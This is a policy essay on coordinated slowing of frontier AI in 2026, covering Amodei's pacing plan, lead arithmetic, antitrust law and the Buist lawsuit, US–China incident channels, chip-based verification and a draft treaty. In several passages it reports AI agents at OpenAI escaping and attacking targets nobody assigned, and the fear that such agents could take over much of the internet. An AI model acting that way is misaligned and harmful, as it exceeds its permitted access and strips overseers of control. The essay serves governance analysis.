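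By its own account, Anthropic used to be something like company A. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that developers' safety promises were worthless. He asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" The weaker policy still allowed restraint. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it might pause even where no promise required it, and it did pause some training that summer, but it could no longer assure rivals in advance that it would.

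### Amodei's plan for slowing down together

If all the leading companies slow down at once, none loses its place to another. The argument for coordinated restraint also depends on the companies using the extra time well and on no developer outside the agreement overtaking them. The second assumption is weaker, because a company or country that never joined has no reason to wait.

Calls for such a slowdown grew during 2026. In June, Anthropic published a warning about AI systems improving themselves and called for a global pause in AI development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The employees' open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also signed it. Siddiqui notes that by 11 September, Altman had told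 OpenAI's staff he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals.

The next day Anthropic's chief executive published a plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And in the break-ins at OpenAI, a group of agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over a large share of the internet's computers. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

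Amodei thought a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now considers current models a rich source of evidence about what goes wrong and why. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers use it for alignment research.

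His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects some of this to need government support, partly because of antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

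Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all endorsed the idea of slowing down. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, challenged the companies to do it without waiting for government. The challenge is fair, since no law obliges a company to train its next model as soon as it can. Whether the companies could meet it depends on whether they are in a stag hunt, where credible assurances might be enough, or a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI seems to think they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action by companies with government measures that "shift incentives" and make monitoring easier.

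Amodei's first step, admitting outside evaluators, has spread beyond Anthropic. The White House accord called on its six signatories to accept outside assessment, and on 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including METR, would begin work at the company. OpenAI had its own reasons to accept scrutiny after a summer of incidents, so Anthropic's example may not have been decisive. This step is also the easiest, because a company can admit evaluators without slowing its training.

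*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turns the plan into an outline for legislation based on five principles. The law would require developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. It would also pace frontier development and set speed limits to keep AI from reaching full recursive self-improvement, in which it builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. His proposal falls short of the global pause that Anthropic called for in June.

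Anthropic also took two steps alone, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). It postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January 2027. Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. A company that trained four such models a year would lose at most 56 days to this rule, and probably far fewer, because its researchers could keep using older models. Amodei calls the rule experimental and presents it as a small first step towards a speed limit.

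Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay later that day. They proposed shared safety standards and limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The heads of two rival companies now favour some common limit on the pace of AI, but they have not agreed on what to measure or where to set the limit.

### How far a lead can stretch

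A company or group of companies that is ahead can slow down for a while without being overtaken. Suppose it runs at a fraction s of full speed for t months while its nearest rival continues at full speed. The rival makes t months of progress and the leader makes st months, so the lead shrinks by (1 − s)t months, and a lead of L months lasts L/(1 − s) months. At half speed, a three-month lead lasts six months and a seven-month lead lasts fourteen. If the leader wants to keep one month of its lead, it can run at half speed for four months in the first case and twelve in the second.

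Those two leads match published estimates of how far the best models with downloadable weights, which come from China, trail the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the researcher Sebastian Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Neither figure measures the whole American lead over China, because OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger models they have not released, and Chinese companies may have some too.

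A leader that runs at half speed keeps its lead for longer than one that stops, but it doesn't gain more time for safety. In six months at half speed, it makes three months of progress, which puts it three months behind where it would have been, the same delay as stopping for three months. If the rival never slows, the leader can gain no more extra time than the length of its lead.

When the leading developer slows down, its rivals may slow down too, because they learn from its published research, copy its products and sometimes train on its models' outputs. Suppose they all start at the same speed and the rivals slow by half as much as the leader. If the leader drops to half speed, the rivals drop to three-quarters speed, and the gap closes half as fast as it would if only the leader slowed down.

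| Lead | Leader's speed | Lead lasts if rivals do not slow | Lead lasts if rivals slow half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Full stop | 3 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | Half | 6 months | 12 months |
| 3 months | Three-quarters | 12 months | 24 months |
| 7 months | Full stop | 7 months | 14 months |
| 7 months | Half | 14 months | 28 months |
| 7 months | Three-quarters | 28 months | 56 months |

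More generally, if rivals slow by a fraction k of the leader's own slowdown, the leader gains L/(1 − k) of extra time, where L is its lead. Amodei hopes for a year or two without giving up the American lead. To gain one year from a three-month lead, American companies would need followers to slow by three-quarters as much as the Americans do. With a seven-month lead, about 42 per cent would be enough. Nobody has measured k. It is probably higher for companies that rely heavily on copying, and it would fall if a slowdown led them to invest more in their own research.

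For this reason Amodei's plan needs either its third step, coordination with China, or a longer lead. The arithmetic also depends on progress being steady. A leader whose models speed up its own research might widen its lead by racing, and would give up that gain by slowing down.

A company that slows down alone has a much smaller lead to lose, because its nearest rivals are other American companies. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index on 28 October 2026. Three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places. If the leading company is only a month ahead and slows to half speed, it loses its lead in two months. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead may therefore rarely apply, and when it does apply, it could soon expire.

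### What has slowed, and what has not

OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and much of its research continued during them, so they reduced its lead by less than a month. The clearest other delays by early December were OpenAI withholding GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic postponing its next pre-training run. No agreement bound the American companies to a common pace.

Model releases did not slow in the autumn, though the leaders of at least two of the companies releasing them had endorsed a slowdown. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, and Artificial Analysis titled its assessment *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about two months of holding back GPT-6.1. In China, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in November.

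Releases reflect a slowdown only after a delay, however, because companies train and test a model well before they sell it. Altman had warned that the August pause would affect later models, and Anthropic's postponed run could not have produced anything by November. If the restraint was substantial, longer gaps between major models, or smaller improvements from one to the next, should appear in 2027.

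Even a large slowdown might feel modest to users. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, halving it would only return the company to its 2024 and 2025 speed.

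## Where safety cooperation becomes illegal collusion

A shared limit on the pace of AI would be an agreement between competitors about what they sell and when, which is the kind of agreement cartels make. When oil producers agree to pump less, the price rises and each earns more per barrel. AI developers that agreed to release a new model every six months instead of every three would save money on training, and none would have to fear losing subscribers to a rival's better model in the meantime. Customers would pay the same price for older products. The terms of the agreement could be the same whether the developers wanted the delay to increase their profits or only to test their models properly.

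### How American law judges agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would outlaw many ordinary business deals, so courts use two tests. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, courts treat nakedly anti-competitive conduct, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, as illegal per se, which means they condemn it without weighing its benefits. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which compares the benefits for competition with the harm.

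Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can reply that it helps competition, for example by giving buyers a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. If two developers agreed to delay their releases to make them safer, a plaintiff might argue that a shared test would have made them just as safe without the delay.

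Safety is a difficult defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), an unnamed antitrust expert says this ruling arguably prevents courts from offsetting harm to competition with other kinds of benefit. A court can count a model's safety for its users, because it makes the model a better product. But much of the harm from unsafe AI would fall on people who never bought it, and a court might give their safety no weight.

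Companies have more freedom to agree on a restriction when it is part of a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary to it. Lawyers call this the ancillary restraints doctrine. *Competitor Collaborations in the Age of AI* (Naranjo, Satia and Pfeiffer, 2026) examines how the doctrine separates lawful AI partnerships from unlawful coordination. If two developers found the same flaw in their containment software and stopped risky training for two weeks while they repaired it together, they could plausibly defend the stoppage as part of the repair. A one-year limit on all training would be much harder to defend.

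These tests suggest a rough order of risk.

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Low | Access to rivals' unreleased models and private research |
| Shared incident reports | Low to moderate | Details of future prices, release dates or research plans |
| Common release standards | Moderate | Rules that newcomers cannot meet, or that fix release dates |
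| Agreed limits on speed | High | No joint safety project that needs the limit |

A coordinated pause belongs in the last row. Another Lawfare article quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Terms like these would reassure rivals, but they would also give a plaintiff written proof that direct competitors had agreed when to bring products to market. Leaving the terms vague would make the agreement harder to prove in court, but it would also make it easier for a company to break.

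### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his plan for pacing, four consumers filed the first lawsuit over the slowdown. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in northern California. The four pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that subscriptions are worth less because the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want triple damages and a court order to stop the coordination.

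The case relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that its joint work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

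Proving that the companies made an agreement will be difficult, because supporting a slowdown differs from promising one, and the companies had named no speed, date or method of measurement. Lehane's statement is better evidence because it describes rivals working together, but shared work on tests or safeguards would be far less suspect than a limit on training. As Stan reports it, the statement did not cover SpaceXAI, so the case against that company seems to rest mainly on Musk's public endorsement.

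The subscribers also have to show that they would have had better models sooner without an agreement. That could be difficult, since Google kept releasing models rapidly that autumn and OpenAI paused training because of its own security incidents. The companies' biggest legal problem may be that, like the engineers in 1978, they cannot assume a court will accept public safety as a reason to compete less.

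No ruling appears to have been reported by early December, and the allegations remain unproven.

Even a weak case can discourage cooperation. If ten million people paid $20 a month, and an illegal slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5 per cent less for a year, they would lose $120 million, which a court would triple to $360 million. The threat of such a suit also means that companies need more trust in each other to cooperate. In the first example of the five-factor game, mutual cooperation was worth 4 to each company and the trust threshold was two-thirds. If expected legal costs reduce that 4 to 3.5, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. If they reduce it below 3, the payoff from defecting alone, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

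### A narrow waiver or a moat

Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their discussions. The first official response, on 15 September, was hostile. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he thought such companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Ferguson was giving his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and noted that Trump would set federal policy on AI.

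The administration later called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is anything that protects a company from competitors. The article reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Amodei had publicly asked for much less, a waiver for safety conversations, which would let companies compare dangers and tests. A broad exemption could let them decide together how quickly to compete.

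Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official was less dismissive and wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

Many antitrust specialists think genuine safety work needs no exemption. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues that companies have more room for such work than the waiver debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Most of the experts who answered the Chamber, a business lobby, opposed an exemption but saw value in agency guidance. One warned of a long history of companies setting "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". State attorneys general, who can bring their own antitrust cases, also oppose industry-specific exceptions, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement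 Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

The case for guidance is stronger because the federal agencies withdrew their earlier advice on working with competitors. They told businesses to review the statutes and past cases instead, but American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges* points out that many firms lack the expertise to do this. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, would apply the rule of reason to coordination on safety testing and standards. It would also add safe harbours, meaning conduct that the agencies promise not to challenge. The International Center for Law & Economics proposes a safe harbour for sharing warnings about cyberattacks. It would also restore a general safe harbour for collaborations whose members together hold no more than 20 per cent of the market. The leading AI developers almost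 certainly hold more than that, so this safe harbour would not cover them.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules, or the regulator, to serve itself. Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar at George Washington University, makes this charge against Amodei's plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. The company was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public, and the law would require competitors to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already had. Like Gyges, Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators can be independent, and he compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the collapsed energy company Enron.

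Other critics object to the exemption itself. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse", though it also proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, dismissed the White House accord because she considered self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). She fears what the companies will do without rules and wants Congress to act. Ferguson also distrusts the companies, but he fears that new rules would protect them.

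The companies do not seem to have answered the capture charge directly, but their public position contains a partial reply. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver under which the government could mediate, and Altman said that OpenAI welcomed consistent federal safety requirements and needed no exemption to begin. Anthropic has since given evaluators access and postponed its next large training run without waiting for a law to bind its rivals. These steps are evidence that the proposals are not purely a ruse, because a company that wanted only to hold back competitors would not have delayed itself first. The proposed rules could still favour large companies, even if everyone who proposed them was sincere. Audits with a fixed cost of, say, $20 million would barely affect a company with billions in revenue but could keep a small one out. A law could reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers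 whose models pose less danger.

### Lawful ways to coordinate

A company can describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Several of the Chamber's experts favour this route, and one asks for prompt replies. The department could use a letter to approve a shared test or even a short, well-defined pause, but subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue.

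Standards bodies let companies agree on how to test a model and what counts as a pass. The antitrust risk is lower when any developer can take part and the standard doesn't dictate prices or release dates. Mercatus also points to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act as a precedent. Under that law, courts must judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government pay only single damages if they lose an antitrust suit. But the law generally does not protect agreements that restrict members' research outside the joint project, as a slowdown agreement would.

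Government-convened talks are useful mainly for making policy. Competitors may lobby together for a law, and even the *Buist* plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption. But an official's presence does not make a private deal lawful. The signatories of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but a voluntary accord cannot suspend the Sherman Act. The Defense Production Act offers more protection because it gives companies a legal defence for carrying out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence.

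Congress could authorise more than any agency. It could exempt a defined set of agreements, or it could set the limit itself. Companies that slowed down would then be obeying the law rather than making a deal with each other. One expert told the Chamber that statutory rules could soon become obsolete as technology changes and might reflect short-term politics. Agency guidance is easier to amend, but a later administration can withdraw it, so it offers less security for an agreement meant to last for years.

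### What a company could do tomorrow

Section 1 restricts agreements, so it leaves a developer free to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic needed no waiver for their pauses and delays in 2026, or for admitting outside evaluators. A developer could also spend more of its computing power on safety research or publish its test results.

A company may also respond to what its rivals do. MLex (2026) gives the classic example of two petrol stations across the street from each other that raise their prices to the same level at nearly the same time. They break the law only if they are colluding, not if they are just watching each other. Similarly, a developer could see a competitor delay a model and independently decide to delay its own. A public offer to slow down if others do is riskier, because a plaintiff can call it an invitation, as the *Buist* plaintiffs did with Amodei's essay.

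Antitrust law therefore cannot explain why an individual company keeps racing, and competition is a better explanation. But antitrust law does help explain why the companies have not signed a detailed pact. This legal obstacle matters most if they are in a prisoner's dilemma and need a penalty for cheating, such as a contract that makes any company exceeding an agreed limit pay the others. American courts will not enforce a contract to do something the Sherman Act forbids, so such a contract would need either a legal theory that survives the rule of reason or help from Congress.

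## Agreements between the United States and China

Antitrust law does not govern agreements between states, so the United States and China could agree on a shared limit that OpenAI and Anthropic could not agree on without legal risk. But no court could enforce it, and each country suspects that the other would cheat. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed on a few principles and on ways of talking to each other, but not on limits to anything either is building.

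### From nuclear weapons to an incident channel

The earliest agreement came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) says they also agreed to avoid building AI into nuclear command and control systems. That would be a much broader promise, because software that sorts radar signals and recommends a response could shape a launch decision even if a president still gave the order.

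Each country has good reason to keep humans in charge of its own nuclear weapons whatever the other does, so the promise required little sacrifice. Outsiders cannot check it, since neither country lets the other examine its command systems. The promise is therefore weak evidence of whether either country would accept a limit that put it at a disadvantage.

The United States and China discussed AI again in September 2026, during trade talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). They did not discuss controls on chip exports. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the exchange the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.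 The Biden administration had held a separate AI dialogue with China in Geneva in May 2024.

A few days later Xi made a state visit to Washington, where he and Donald Trump agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and open a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
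|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official could therefore take "SI incident" to mean any AI failure or only one involving a very advanced system. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. The original American proposal covered incidents that amount to national security threats.

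The channel could still be useful. If AI agents escaped from an American company, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese electricity company, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A prompt warning could keep them from retaliating, but it would also reveal that an American company had lost control of a capable system, which gives US officials a reason to stay silent. A government could also pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Without a definition of an incident, neither country can show that the other has failed to report one.

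The governments also want different things from the dialogue. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that, two days after the agreement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be central to governing AI, but that China was willing to keep talking to the United States. Both countries can accept the dialogue partly because it does not settle who should make rules for everyone else.

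### What the November meeting produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command.

No separate session of the dialogue appears to have been reported by early December. The governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, but neither has published testing practices, a definition of an incident or details of how the channel works.

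The main result was an understanding about military AI, which the two governments described differently. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A drone that picks its own target would break a rule about any military decision, but perhaps not one about only major actions.

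The Chinese account of the meeting was more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi said the countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it did not mention a military agreement, the dialogue or the incident channel. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Trump said only that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained by 28 November how the military agreement would work.

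The two presidents plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Research that rivals can share

Governments that will not limit their AI programmes might still work together on making AI safer, as scientists already do. Bucknall and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author.

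Cooperation on safety research can nevertheless harm the country that offers it. Bucknall and colleagues weigh three kinds of risk:

- **More capable AI.** Some safety techniques also make models more useful. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Joint work could advance AI everywhere, or help a rival more than it helps the leader.
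- **Leaked secrets.** Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon can require secret knowledge about weapons.
- **Opportunities for harm.** A partner could hide a backdoor in software that both countries use.

A comparison of four areas of safety research found two that may be particularly suitable for cooperation. One is verification, or how each party checks that the other is keeping an agreement. The other is shared protocols, which are agreed procedures for work such as testing a model or responding to an incident.

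These risks are lower in both areas than in most safety research. A device that detects whether chips are training a model does not make the model more capable. Each country would also have to examine the device before trusting it, so its design is meant to be shared, and a backdoor would be harder to hide. Countries can share a protocol without revealing the model it applies to. For example, they could agree, without disclosing how their agents work, that a developer should cut off an escaped agent's internet access and save its activity records before notifying the other government.

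Cooperation in these areas carries some risk. Research on verification can reveal how a country's data centres work, and a detailed testing protocol could show which dangerous abilities its government fears most. The risk depends as much on which details the countries share as on which topics they choose.

### How inspectors could check an AI agreement

An agreement to slow AI development needs something inspectors can count. People can easily copy and hide algorithms, but frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a few manufacturers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore start with the chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence until it is safe.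 Their system works roughly as follows:

1. Governments find existing chips through compulsory declarations, supply records, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site.
2. They track each new chip from the factory, to prevent smuggling.
3. They require owners to keep any large group of chips in a monitored facility. The limit outside such facilities is the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
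4. Inspectors establish whether the chips are training new models or only running existing ones.
5. They compare the size of each training run with the agreed limit, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that a chip performs.

Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. The United States and China would also gather their own evidence, so neither would have to rely on an international body's findings. This would make the results easier to trust, but it would let a rival's inspectors into buildings that may hold commercial and military secrets.

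A country that violated an agreement could hide it by keeping chips it bought before tracking began, training in a secret military facility, or disguising training as ordinary use. Disguising training is becoming easier because, in reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time producing a model's attempts at a task, which can look much like answering customers' questions.

A small hidden stock of chips could be enough to break a limit on training. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 10²⁴ operations in one training run and let anyone own up to 16 chips without monitoring. Running at half its maximum speed with low-precision arithmetic, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would take about two years to reach the limit. A thousand hidden chips, worth about $31 million at 2025 prices, would reach it in less than 12 days. If a country owned a million such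 chips, inspectors who found 99.9 per cent of them would still miss a thousand.

However, the limit is very low. A hidden site with a thousand chips would take more than three years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so inspection is much easier if the agreement covers only the largest training runs.

| What inspectors need to know | What they could use now | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Where existing chips are | Supply records, electricity data, intelligence, whistleblowers | A complete count of chips sold before tracking |
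| Where new chips go | Records from the few manufacturers | Access to every factory, including those in China |
| What the chips are doing | Inspectors in the building | Tamper-resistant monitoring in the chips that both countries trust |
| Whether anyone is secretly improving algorithms | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | A reliable way to find a small research team |

Inspectors could examine a declared training run more closely by repeating parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, and inspectors would rerun the training for randomly chosen intervals to see whether they got the same results. If the developer had falsified 2 per cent of the intervals and the inspectors reran 100, they would have an 87 per cent chance of catching at least one falsified interval. The inspectors would need a computer that neither country could secretly control.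 This method cannot detect undeclared training runs.

The United States and the Soviet Union once had to develop verification methods together. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough from a distance. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The treaty came into force in 1990. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping arms control to progress.

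The United States and China could try something similar with AI before agreeing to any limit. Each could open an unimportant group of chips to the other's inspectors and challenge them to detect a concealed training run. AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear testing, though, because distant seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion, while a training run gives off no comparable signal.

### Restraint in exchange for knowledge

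*The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which a leader shares other discoveries with a laggard in exchange for the laggard's restraint. The bargain is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, accept the agency's inspections and receive help with peaceful nuclear technology.

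A simple calculation shows when such a bargain holds. Suppose that if the laggard races, it overtakes the leader with probability q. Winning instead of losing is worth V to either country. The laggard's decision to race also adds r to the probability of a disaster that costs each country D. Racing is then worth qV − rD to the laggard, so it will accept a deal that gives it benefits B if

B ≥ qV − rD.

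The leader gains in two ways if the laggard stops, because it is no longer at risk of being overtaken and a disaster is less likely. It will offer the deal if its cost of sharing, C, satisfies

C ≤ qV + rD.

If V = 100, q = 20 per cent, D = 200 and r = 5 per cent, the laggard needs benefits worth at least 10, and the leader will give up as much as 30. The two can make a deal as long as the leader loses no more from sharing than three times what the laggard gains. A greater danger of disaster makes a deal easier, because the laggard needs less and the leader will give up more.

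The laggard might also take the benefits and race in secret. The leader cannot take knowledge back, so it has to share in stages and stop if it discovers cheating. If the leader has probability d of discovering cheating before it shares anything, the laggard keeps its promise only if dB ≥ qV − rD. At d = 50 per cent, the benefits must be worth at least 20 to the laggard, and the bargain fails if the leader loses more than one and a half times what the laggard gains from sharing.

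The shared knowledge could also help a country that broke the deal win the race. If it raised the laggard's chance of overtaking the leader from 20 to 30 per cent, the benefits would have to be worth 40 to the laggard. The leader would still give up no more than 30, so it would offer the deal only if it lost less than three-quarters of what the laggard gained. The best things to share are therefore valuable to the laggard, easy for the leader to give up and useless in the race. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries gained from preventing an accident, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

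The country leading in AI could share safety techniques or medical discoveries, but China might value computing power more. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. A country could use chips it received to cheat, but it would lose rented computing power in a monitored data centre as soon as its partner caught it cheating. American policy is moving in the opposite direction. AsiaOne reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, including those on foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

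### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues drafted a full international agreement to keep anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, which they think might take decades. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its governing council.

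The draft agreement limits both the size of training runs and research that would make training more efficient.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring required |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect | Prohibited |
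| Use of existing models judged safe | Allowed, with monitoring of large groups of chips |

The upper limit is well below the amount of computation used to train frontier models. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how large a training run must be to be dangerous, and setting it too high could be disastrous.

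A limit on computing power would also weaken over time. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer could stay within the limit and train a model that would originally have needed nine times as much computing power. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well. The research restrictions would be the hardest part to enforce, because a few people can develop an algorithm without a large data centre.

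Members would enforce the agreement through their own laws, inspections and intelligence services. The draft predicts that most other countries would join a coalition led by the two most powerful states, in return for security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The agreement would be uncooperative towards countries that refused. Economic sanctions could put pressure on them, and if one still tried to build dangerous AI, the coalition would have to "sufficiently suppress" its work.

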